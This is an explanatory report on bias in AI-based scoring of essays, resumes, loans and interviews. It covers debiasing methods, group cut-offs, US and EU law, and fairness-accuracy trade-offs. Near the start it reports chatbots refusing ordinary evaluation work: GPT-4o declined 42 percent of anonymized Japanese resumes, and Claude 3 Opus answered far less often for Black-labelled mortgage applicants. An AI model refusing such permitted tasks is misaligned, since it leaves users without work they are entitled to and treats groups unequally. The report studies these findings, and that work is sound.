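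Passing a test with swapped names doesn't prove that a model will be fair on other requests. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave open models mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with different races. The models' decisions showed no bias, but information about the applicant's group persisted inside the models and grew stronger from layer to layer, so it might affect decisions when the request changes.

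Anonymization can also cause refusals. GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42 percent of the Japanese resumes when a placeholder replaced the name, so Hoffstedde and colleagues had to leave the model out of that comparison. Stating a person's group can have a similar effect. In the mortgage study, Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly all white applicants but for only 74 percent of those labelled Black. A developer who compares only the completed scores would miss this difference in treatment.

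### The same number can mean something else

A score can be interpreted only in light of the procedure that produced it, including the instructions. In the hiring study by Gerszberg and colleagues, asking for reasons made the models 15 to 26 percent less likely to hire an applicant, and 34 to 40 percent less likely when the request already included the diversity statement. If a model would have hired 50 of 100 applicants without being asked for reasons, a 40 percent drop means that it hires 30 when asked, even though the resumes are the same.

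The "use no bias" instruction also lowered the recommended mortgage interest rates for white applicants, by 0.11 percentage points on average, or about $360 in the first year on a $334,000 loan. Black applicants' rates fell by 0.32 points, so the gap narrowed. A lender that added the instruction halfway through the year would charge two identical white applicants different rates depending on when they applied.

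Telling the model to be fair also reduced the influence of the credit score. For white applicants, an extra 61 points on the credit score lowered the interest rate by 0.63 percentage points without the instruction and by 0.58 with it. The lender couldn't undo this by adding the same amount to every rate, because the effect differs between strong and weak applications. A similar instruction could bring an essay scorer's marks for strong and weak essays closer together and change which students fall below the pass mark.

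Removing names had no such side effect in the Japanese study. Apart from the change in the gender gap, average scores moved by less than 0.01 points. This is an advantage over instructions when scores from different years have to be comparable.

A school that changes the model's instructions should therefore treat it as a new scoring model. It can score the same human-rated essays under the old and new wording, then compare the averages, the spread of scores and the number of students who pass, both overall and for each group. If the school checks only the gap between groups, it could miss that more students in every group fail under the new wording.

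## Can scores be corrected afterwards, and is that allowed?

Anyone who has the finished scores can correct them with simple arithmetic, even if another company owns the model, but the law is often a bigger obstacle. The most direct corrections apply a different rule to each group, which US law forbids for employment tests. EU law lets companies use data on traits such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, but that permission doesn't extend to setting separate pass marks. Corrections that ignore group membership are easier to defend, though they can remove part of what the test measures.

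### A separate cut-off for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the model alone and replace its single cut-off with one for each group g:

accept if M > t_g

where M is the model's score. To choose the cut-offs, the developer needs past cases with known scores, groups and true outcomes. After that, the system needs only each new person's score and group. The developer can aim for equalized odds or for a weaker condition called equal opportunity:

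P(accept | qualified, A) = P(accept | qualified, B)

Equal opportunity gives qualified people the same chance in both groups and places no requirement on unqualified people.

Suppose a university uses a machine-scored essay to fill 87 places on a course, and 100 native speakers and 100 English learners apply. Anyone who would pass the course counts as qualified.

| Essay score | Native speakers, qualified | Native speakers, unqualified | English learners, qualified | English learners, unqualified |
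|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 or more | 42 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 60–65 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 54–59 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Below 54 | 3 | 20 | 12 | 47 |

With one cut-off of 60, the university accepts 85 percent of qualified native speakers but only 50 percent of qualified English learners. If it raises the cut-off to 66 for native speakers and lowers it to 54 for English learners, both figures become 70 percent.

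| | Cut-off of 60 for everyone | Cut-offs of 66 and 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers accepted | 61 | 46 |
| English learners accepted | 26 | 41 |
| Qualified native speakers accepted | 51 of 60 (85%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Qualified English learners accepted | 20 of 40 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Unqualified native speakers accepted | 10 of 40 (25%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Unqualified English learners accepted | 6 of 60 (10%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |

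The 15 English learners who scored from 54 to 59 gain a place, and 8 of them are qualified. The 15 native speakers who scored from 60 to 65 lose theirs, and 9 of them are qualified. The number of qualified students on the course falls only from 71 to 70, but the university now rejects a native speaker with a 65 and accepts an English learner with a 54.

Predictive parity also gets worse with two cut-offs. With one, 84 percent of accepted native speakers and 77 percent of accepted English learners are qualified. With two, the figures are 91 and 68 percent.

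If the university had more places, it could lower the cut-off to 54 for everyone, and nobody would lose a place. It would then accept 95 percent of qualified native speakers and 70 percent of qualified English learners, so the gap would shrink from 35 to 25 points. But it would need 118 places, and half of the unqualified native speakers would get in.

### When separate cut-offs are not enough

The cut-offs of 66 and 54 don't satisfy equalized odds, because unqualified English learners get in more than twice as often as unqualified native speakers. No other pair of cut-offs in the example works, apart from accepting or rejecting everyone, because the model is worse at telling who is qualified among English learners than among native speakers.

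Hardt and colleagues solve this by having the system accept everyone above an upper cut-off, reject everyone below a lower one, and draw lots for people in between. In the example, the university could get the same effect by ignoring the scores of about one native speaker in five and giving each of those speakers a 70 percent chance of a place. It would then accept 70 percent of the qualified applicants and 22 percent of the unqualified ones in both groups. This doesn't help the English learners, because its only effect is to admit about five more unqualified native speakers.

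A system with equalized odds generally has to judge everyone as inaccurately as the group it judges worst. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lost accuracy hurts the company, which can reduce the loss by collecting better data. They recommend post-processing only when better data and features can no longer be obtained.

A less wasteful solution is to let the model leave some cases undecided. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) shows that a system can equalize both error rates and both predictive values across groups among the cases it decides, if it hands the others to a separate process. A testing company could send uncertain essays to human raters, for example. This avoids the conflict Chouldechova proved, but only for the essays the machine scores, so the human decisions need checking too.

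### What the criteria cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that makes money on borrowers whose default risk is below 18 percent, which corresponds to the common cut-off score of 620.

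| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each race | 100% |
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With the same cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not default found it much harder to get a loan than other non-defaulters did. Demographic parity reversed this. Equalized odds cost the lender far more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

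To know whether a correction is justified, someone has to examine what the score measures, because data on scores, outcomes and group membership can't show this. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases in which these data are identical. In one, the score combines a valid measure of risk with the applicant's race. In the other, it uses only wealth, which determines whether people repay and also differs by race. Equalized odds requires the same adjustment in both cases, although it removes racial profiling in the first and compensates a group for being poorer in the second.

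### Recalibration by group

A score of 3 may predict different results for different groups. Recalibration replaces it with the average outcome of people from the same group who received the same score:

M′ = E(Y | M, G)

Y is the outcome, such as a later grade or, in most scoring systems, a human rating. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) notes that no other estimate based on score and group has a smaller average squared error.

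Recalibration can widen the gap between the scores of equally good answers. The human ratings in Loukina and colleagues' data are noisy, so recalibrating them to the expected true level would move each rating about a third of the way towards the average for the speaker's native-language group. A rating of 3 would become about 3.12 for a German speaker and 2.76 for a Japanese speaker. These estimates are more accurate on average, but the Japanese speaker gets a lower score only because other Japanese speakers did worse. Training a separate model for each native language had the same drawback.

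Recalibration therefore suits a user who wants a given score to predict the same outcome regardless of who receives it. Even then, a shared cut-off does not usually produce predictive parity, because one group may have more people far above the cut-off than the other. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning recalibrated scores into acceptances and rejections that are each equally reliable across groups. The method requires no retraining, but it does require knowing each person's group, and for some sets of groups no decision rule can achieve this.

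### Correcting a whole batch at once

Constrained prediction chooses everyone's scores together. If p(s | i) is the probability that the model assigns to score s for essay i, the program picks the scores sᵢ that maximize

Σ log p(sᵢ | i), subject to |average score of A − average score of B| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. The program changes the scores that the model was least sure about. It would raise an essay with a 51 percent probability of a 3 and 49 percent of a 4 before one with a 90 percent probability of a 3.

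This constraint is a form of demographic parity, so it removes real differences in skill too. A constraint on essays with the same human rating would be better, but new essays usually have no rating. A student's score also depends on who else is in the batch, so the same essay could get a 3 in March and a 4 in June.

### Using a person's other answers

Testing programmes often have more evidence about a person than one essay. Best linear prediction combines it into an estimate of the true score T:

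T̂ = a + b₁M + b₂H + b₃S

H is a human rating, if there is one, and S is the person's result on the rest of the test. Analysts choose a and the weights b to minimize the average of (T − T̂)². The same formula applies to everyone, but it can still disadvantage a group. If English learners write better than their other results suggest, the weight on S will pull their writing scores down.

A penalized version reduces this by minimizing

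E[(T − T̂)²] + λ × Σ p_g × (E[T̂ − T | g])²

where p_g is the group's share of test-takers and λ sets the importance of the groups' average errors. Analysts need group membership to choose the weights, but not to score a new person.

Shrinkage is a simpler correction. It moves the model's score towards the score E that the person's other answers would lead one to expect:

final score = w × E + (1 − w) × M

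To calculate E, analysts estimate the person's proficiency θ from the other answers, work out the probability of each possible score at that proficiency, and average the scores weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a model that scores speaking gives someone a 2, but E based on their reading and listening answers is 3. With w = 0.25 the final score is 2.25, and with w = 0.5 it is 2.5.

Shrinkage reduces differential item functioning (DIF) because people with the same θ have the same E. If the model scores one group 0.4 points lower than equally proficient people from another group, shrinkage reduces the difference to (1 − w) × 0.4, which is 0.3 points for w = 0.25 and 0.2 for w = 0.5, before rounding. The correction works for every group at once and doesn't require knowing which group a person belongs to.

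But shrinkage reduces real differences by the same proportion. If someone speaks a full point better than their reading and listening suggest, they keep only half of that advantage with w = 0.5. With w = 1 the DIF disappears, as it did in an experiment on the ELPA21 speaking test, but then the speaking answers don't count at all. A developer could apply shrinkage only to tasks with substantial DIF, but that would be a mistake if the DIF came from a skill the task is supposed to measure, such as vocabulary. Shrinkage also assumes that the other answers are free of the bias.

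### What a user gains and gives up

All these methods except constrained prediction need only finished scores and some past data, so they work on a rented chatbot. Constrained prediction also needs the model's probabilities, which the chatbot's supplier may not provide. The methods are also easy to adjust. A school can try several values of w in an afternoon, whereas adversarial training requires retraining the model for each new setting.

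Post-processing can also get closer to a chosen fairness target than changing the training objective can. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) compared the two approaches on several datasets, including one of short biographies. Changing the training objective could give higher accuracy, but in most cases it could not reach the same level of fairness, particularly with more than two outcome categories. The paper attributes this to the optimization problem, which is much easier for correcting finished scores than for training a fair model. It also warns that very strict fairness on the data used to fit the correction may not carry over to new people.

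That warning matters most for small groups. The university in the example estimated its acceptance rate for qualified English learners from 40 people. A rate of 70 percent based on 40 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the cut-offs could easily be wrong by several points.

Separate cut-offs and recalibration also require knowing each applicant's group at scoring time. Some people will decline to give it, and others have a reason to misreport it if it affects their chances. If the "true outcome" is a human rating that includes a deduction for English learners, the correction will preserve that deduction.

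### The American ban on adjusting employment tests

In the 1980s, the US Department of Labor used the General Aptitude Test Battery to refer people to employers, and converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own racial group. A committee of the National Academies recommended continuing to adjust scores, possibly in this way.

In the United States, Section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers tests used to select or refer people for jobs and promotions, and it makes no exception for adjustments that correct a proven bias.

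| Correction to a hiring test | Does scoring use the applicant's group? | Position under section 106 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs by race or sex | Yes | Forbidden |
| Recalibration by race or sex | Yes | Forbidden |
| Constrained prediction with a limit on group gaps | Yes | Very probably forbidden |
| Shrinkage, with the same formula for everyone | No | Not forbidden by its wording |
| Changes to training, with the same model for everyone | No | Disputed |

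The list includes national origin but not native language. A correction for Japanese speakers would be hard to distinguish from one for people from Japan. The scope of the ban is also uncertain, because section 106 does not define "employment related tests". A scored essay or recorded interview clearly resembles one, while a chatbot that ranks resumes is less like a traditional test.

### Does the ban cover choices made in training?

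Lawyers disagree about whether a developer may use race or sex in training a model that then scores everyone by the same rules. Supporters argue that nobody alters any results, because the model applies one formula and one cut-off and doesn't use an applicant's race in the calculation. They also point to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones. The Court ruled against the city, but said that employers may consider how to design a test fairly before they give it. Training happens before applicants are scored, so it looks more like designing a test than throwing out its results.

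The argument against is that a developer can use training to achieve what section 106 forbids. If a company retrains its model until a certain proportion of Black applicants pass, it has arguably adjusted their scores in advance. Section 107 of the same Act also prohibits employment practices in which race or sex is even one motivating factor, so a rejected applicant could argue that the company chose its model because of race.

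Some methods probably carry more legal risk than others. Counterfactual data augmentation trains a model to give "women's team" and "men's team" the same weight, which is close to what discrimination law already requires. Hickman and colleagues' most extreme training data, where Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded 1.4 times as often as white ones, would be much harder to defend. Concept erasure falls somewhere between the two, because it changes how the model processes each application but applies the same formula to everyone.

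### Pressure from the opposite direction

American law has also discouraged employers from leaving large gaps alone. Under section 105 of the Act, a practice whose results disadvantage a group (a disparate impact) is unlawful unless the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer can also lose if it refuses a suitable alternative with less impact. In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, Gottfredson described this as a legal bind, because employers could often avoid disparate impact only by giving unlawful preferences. She argued that valid, unbiased tests will keep producing unequal results as long as job-related skills differ between groups. Her argument is about unbiased tests, so it doesn't help an employer whose scoring model introduces a gap of its own.

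In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the EEOC then moved to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. But an executive order can't repeal section 105, and applicants can still sue. The government's Uniform Guidelines on employee selection were also still in the online Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. They treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it.

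Adjusting scores by race is therefore riskier for an employer than it was a few years ago, while federal action over a gap between groups is less of a risk. The employer's safest options are to remove irrelevant features from the model and to set a sensible cut-off for everyone. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2000), cut-offs should normally be reasonable and match the proficiency an employer would expect in its workforce. If a score of 54 is enough to do the job, requiring 60 excludes capable people from every group.

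Section 106 covers only employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex, so a bank could not simply adopt Hardt and colleagues' separate credit cut-offs. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

### The European Union: high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, which would include most scoring models discussed here. In education, high-risk uses include systems that decide admission, evaluate learning outcomes or assess what level of education someone should receive, according to *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). INNOQ's *Annex III* also lists recruitment and selection, and credit scoring.

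Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that pose little risk, but not those that profile people. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk applies this exclusion even to a tool that assigns children to schools using facts such as where their siblings go. A system that ranks job applicants by their personal qualities would be even less likely to be exempt.

The high-risk rules won't apply to these uses until 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, delayed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covered companies' quality management.

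Systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. Private companies therefore have an incentive to leave an old scorer alone, because redesigning it to make it fairer could bring it under the Act.

### Using sensitive data to correct bias

European data protection law normally restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. This makes it hard to check a model for racial bias. Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed the developers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

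- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
- the developer records why it needed the data.

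The same article extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as schools and employers, and to other kinds of AI, but doesn't require them to look for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked that such processing still be allowed only where strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported, and the final text includes that limit.

These conditions suit some debiasing methods better than others. A developer who uses ethnic data to fit LEACE or to choose the weights in penalized best linear prediction can delete the data afterwards, because scoring a new person doesn't require it. Separate cut-offs require every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete that data. The ban on sharing could also cause problems for a school that would have to send its students' data to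 an outside supplier.

Neither gender nor native language is itself a special category of personal data, although language can reveal ethnic origin. A company could therefore check for gender gaps under ordinary data protection rules, without relying on Article 4a.

Permission to use the data does not include permission to treat people differently. EU discrimination law still applies, and it limits preferences even when they promote equality. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better qualified one of the other sex. A lower cut-off for one sex could be challenged on the same ground, unless the employer could show that a fault in the model had given equally qualified candidates lower scores.

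### What the testing profession expects

American test developers follow the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose current edition dates from 2014. The *Standards* treat a difference in group averages as a reason to investigate but do not require equal results. When people write or speak their answers, developers should collect evidence that the scores are valid for each relevant group. If a score means different things for different groups, they should find out why.

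The usual remedy is to fix the test or its scoring. If a speech model gives lower scores for an accent that doesn't impede understanding, the developer should remove the feature responsible, which corrects the score of everyone with that accent. Adding 0.3 points to every Japanese speaker's score instead would also benefit those whose accent the model never penalised, and wouldn't help a Korean speaker who was penalised for the same reason.

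The *Standards* do allow different treatment for individuals who need it to show what they can do. For instance, a blind student may take a test in braille. Such an accommodation removes an obstacle before the student answers, and the same scoring rules then apply.

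## How much accuracy does debiasing cost?

How much accuracy is lost depends mainly on what the developer tries to equalize. If two groups really deserve to pass at different rates, forcing them to pass at the same rate must produce errors. Removing a cue unrelated to the skill may not reduce accuracy, and can even improve it. In the best hiring data, a penalty in training removed a third of the gap between Black and White applicants with almost no loss of predictive power. Removing nearly all of the gap reduced predictive power much more.

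### When a loss is unavoidable

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit for every model that satisfies demographic parity:

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

Here p is a group's base rate, the proportion of its members who are truly qualified. The error rate is the proportion of the group that the model classifies wrongly. The proof has three steps:

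1. Suppose the model accepts a share q of group A. Each error changes the number accepted by one, because it either lets in an unqualified person or keeps out a qualified one. To accept q instead of p_A, the model must therefore be wrong about at least |p_A − q| of the group.
2. Under demographic parity the model also accepts a share q of group B, so it is wrong about at least |p_B − q| of that group.
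3. The distance from p_A to q plus the distance from q to p_B can't be less than the distance from p_A to p_B.

Suppose that 40 of 100 applicants from group A are qualified, and 20 of 100 from group B.

| Accepted from each group | Fewest possible errors, A | Fewest possible errors, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

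The total never falls below 20, so at least one group has an error rate of 10 percent or more, however good the model is. Overall accuracy can hide this. If group B makes up a tenth of applicants, a model that accepts 40 percent of each group can have an overall error rate of 2 percent while being wrong about 20 percent of group B.

The same argument applies to scores. If a scorer gives two groups the same average score, its average absolute errors for the two groups must add up to at least the real difference between the groups' averages.

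Allowing a gap in acceptance rates lowers the limit by the size of the gap. With an allowed gap of 5 percentage points, the error rates in the example must add up to at least 15 percent instead of 20. Equalized odds and accuracy parity have no such limit, because a perfect model satisfies both. Accuracy parity requires equal error rates, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) offers it as an alternative.

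The limit restricts how accurate a model could be, but it can't be used to predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose. Zhao and Gordon also trained a network to predict who earned at least $50,000 from American census records, using adversarial training to hide gender from it. In these records, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earned that much.

| Weight on the critic | Overall error | Men's and women's error rates added together | Gap in share predicted to be high earners |
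|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

With a weight of 5, most of the gap disappeared and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The lower limit on error for a gap of 3.2 points is 19.7 − 3.2 = 16.5 percent. The original network's error was already far above that, so the limit didn't require any loss of accuracy. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points and lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points, a loss that came from the training method.

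### When accuracy need not fall

Removing some shortcuts improves accuracy because the shortcuts are themselves errors. If a speech scorer marks down an accent that human raters ignore, its scores for those speakers are too low compared with the ratings. Removing the deduction improves agreement with the raters and narrows the score gap between those speakers and others. Swapping "he" and "she" in training texts had a similar effect on pronoun resolution, where accuracy rose slightly.

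Debiasing lowers a scorer's agreement with human raters more when it removes a shortcut that helps predict their ratings. Essay length is one such shortcut, so a developer who makes a scorer rely less on length will probably lose some agreement, even if the scores become a better measure of writing.

Accuracy can also appear to fall because the reference ratings are wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 English learners deserve to pass a writing test, but raters fail 10 of those 50.

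| Model | Agreement with the ratings | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters exactly | 100% | 90% |
| Also passes 8 of the 10 | 92% | 98% |

A developer who sees only the middle column will conclude that debiasing lowered accuracy by 8 points. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies this situation in theory, with training data that misrepresent one group, for instance because of biased labels. It argues that a fairness constraint can then make a model more accurate on the true distribution. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) similarly assumes that a biased process has altered labels that were originally correct. In practice, nobody can observe the original labels, and if the raters were right to fail those 10 students, the second model made 8 mistakes.

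*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how the effect of reweighting depends on whether the labels are accurate. If a minority group has a higher rate of postpartum depression than other patients and its records are accurate, reweighting the training data will lower the group's predicted risk, so the model will miss more cases. But if doctors screen that group less often, the records will show too few cases, and reweighting may correct part of the error.

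### Validity and group gaps in hiring

Industrial psychologists call this conflict the "diversity–validity dilemma" and have studied it for decades. Validity here means how well a score predicts job performance, usually expressed as a correlation. Tests of cognitive ability, for example, predict performance well but produce large score differences between racial groups.

Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, studied 32,989 people who applied for teaching jobs at one American organisation and answered four questions on video. The researchers turned the transcripts into 16,285 predictors. Of these, 15,517 recorded whether the applicant had used a particular word, and the other 768 were embeddings from a RoBERTa language model. They trained a regression to predict the performance ratings of the 13,518 applicants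 whom the organisation hired, and kept 30 percent of all applicants for testing.

Such a model can easily learn to rely on words that merely signal a speaker's demographic group. Rottman and colleagues point out that if managers rate men lower, "my husband" may become a useful predictor just because it suggests that the speaker is a woman.

They compared two remedies. The first, predictor removal, divides each predictor's contribution to the group gaps by its contribution to the predictions. It deletes the 100 predictors with the highest ratios, retrains the model and repeats the process, up to 40 times. The second adds a penalty to the training objective:

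β × Σ (group's average predicted score − overall average predicted score)²

The sum covers groups defined by ethnicity, gender and age. A larger β puts more weight on giving every group the same average. In the table, gaps are in standard deviations, and a negative number means the first group scored lower.

| Setting | Validity | Black–White gap | Asian–White gap | 40 or older–under 40 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
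| No debiasing | 0.556 | −0.62 | −0.29 | −0.52 |
| 1,000 predictors removed | 0.509 | −0.34 | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| 2,000 removed | 0.468 | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| 3,000 removed | 0.443 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 4,000 removed | 0.418 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.553 | −0.53 | −0.27 | −0.41 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.543 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| β = 1 | 0.521 | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| β = 3 | 0.501 | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
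| β = 10 | 0.488 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| β = 30 | 0.484 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| β = 100 | 0.482 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

The gap between Latino and White applicants, initially 0.23, also nearly disappeared under both methods. The initial gender gap was small, at 0.07. Removing 4,000 predictors reversed it, so that men scored 0.07 higher than women.

The penalty was clearly better than removing predictors. At a Black–White gap of 0.07, validity was 0.488 with the penalty and 0.418 with removal. Removal deletes a predictor entirely, even one strongly related to performance, whereas the penalty can reduce its weight a little and adjust the others to compensate. The first reductions in the gap also lost the least validity. Setting β to 0.3 reduced the gap by a third, and the drop in validity, 0.013, was not statistically significant. At β = 100, the model explained a quarter less of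 the variation in performance ratings than the original model did.

Whether that is a real loss depends on whether the ratings were accurate. Black teachers' performance ratings averaged 0.44 standard deviations below White teachers'. The original model overpredicted Black teachers' ratings by 0.13 standard deviations relative to White teachers'. With β = 100, the overprediction was 0.42, almost as large as the difference in the ratings. This corrects the ratings if managers rated Black teachers unfairly, but it overrates Black applicants if the ratings were accurate. Rottman and colleagues leave this question open, and their data aren't enough to answer it.

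The study has other weak points. HireVue, which sells interview software, employed the researchers. An algorithm inferred each applicant's group from a name and a video thumbnail, and got ethnicity right only 87 percent of the time. Ratings existed only for the people hired, so nobody knows how well the scores would have predicted the performance of rejected applicants.

Hickman and colleagues found smaller losses of accuracy when they oversampled successful minority applicants, and the size of the loss depended on the model's inputs. With their most extreme training data, the best model that used only interviews lost 0.6 points of accuracy, while the best model that also used questionnaires lost 2.7. The ratio of success rates improved by a similar amount in both.

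### Letting people choose from the whole curve

Plotting validity against the group gap for every setting gives a trade-off curve. The settings worth considering are on its Pareto front, which *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) defines as the options for which no alternative is at least as good on both goals and better on one. In Rottman and colleagues' data, removing 4,000 predictors is not on the front for validity and the Black–White gap. Setting β = 10 gives higher validity and a marginally smaller gap, so an employer can rule out removing 4,000 predictors without deciding how much validity to give up for fairness.

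Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, note that people may not know which trade-off between accuracy and fairness they prefer until they see how the system performs at each one. Training a separate model for every trade-off would be slow, so they train one network to produce the weights of a second, which lets a user request a classifier for any trade-off. They applied this method to BERT and two older types of network, but for detecting abusive posts, not for scoring people's work.

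*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how a bank and representatives of the people it assesses might use such a curve. They first look at the most profitable rule and the fairest one, then discuss the rules in between. A few of these score well on fairness, benefit both men and women, and still make a profit. The method prevents the group from choosing a rule that is needlessly bad for everybody, but it doesn't determine which rule is right.

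Curves of accuracy against fairness often have a similar shape across fields. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) reports that credit scorecards lose little predictive power with the first gains in fairness, but a lot under very strict standards. The census and hiring results above follow the same pattern.

A developer's fairness-accuracy curve shows only what the methods tried so far can do. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best curve that any model could achieve. If a developer's model falls well short of that curve, a better method could sacrifice less accuracy. The estimate needs "soft labels", such as a 70 percent probability that an essay deserves to pass, but most essays have only one or two ratings from which to calculate that probability. The ideal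 model may also use a different cut-off for each group, which American employers can't legally do with hiring tests, so they may be unable to achieve the best curve.

When data are limited, any estimate of the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy is uncertain. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show that this uncertainty affects groups unequally and work out how best to divide a fixed number of training examples between them.

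### Levelling down

A gap can also close because the better-served group does worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They imagine a screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. The developer first has it label more borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk. The system then misses more cancers in white patients without helping any Black patients.

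Fairness methods lower the better-served group's results because they usually look for the most accurate model that has no gap between groups. Changing the decisions the model is least certain about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these decisions. Raising one group partway and lowering the other therefore loses less accuracy than raising the first group all the way. In the census experiment by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, nearly all of the narrowing among high earners came from lowering the better-served group's results.

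A loss for one group isn't always levelling down in this sense. If a university has 87 places, admitting more English learners means admitting fewer native speakers. A writing test with a fixed pass mark doesn't limit how many people can pass, so failing more native speakers doesn't help English learners.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found levelling down when he applied separate cut-offs for equalized odds to predictions from American census data. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and in the least accurately classified combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives equal weight to positive and negative cases, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for that group. A rule against losing more than one point would have rejected nearly all of these models.

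Debiasing can make a model worse for one group, though, without much change in overall accuracy. Ionescu and colleagues simulated several situations 3,000 times each. In one, 13.5 percent of a minority group had a condition, compared with 10 percent of the majority. Reweighting the training data narrowed the gap between the groups' miss rates, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The weights make group and outcome unrelated in the training data, so they push the model towards demographic parity even if the developer only wanted more equal error rates.

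Levelling down can also occur in systems already in use. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to show certain advertisements more evenly across groups. The system improved results on the settlement's fairness measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

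To detect levelling down, a developer has to report each group's results separately, before and after the change. Suppose a school tests two ways of debiasing an essay scorer:

| | Deserving native speakers who pass | Deserving English learners who pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Method 1 | 71% | 71% | 0 points |
| Method 2 | 90% | 82% | 8 points |

Reporting only the last column makes method 1 look better, though it helps 1 in 100 deserving English learners and fails 19 in 100 deserving native speakers who used to pass. A report should also include how many undeserving students pass, since a scorer that passes everyone would reach 100 percent in both groups. For small groups, Tomar's results suggest training the original model twice with different random seeds as a baseline. The hardest-hit group in his data seemed to lose 7.6 points more than the whole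 population, but two runs of the unchanged model differed by 5.6 points on the same measure.

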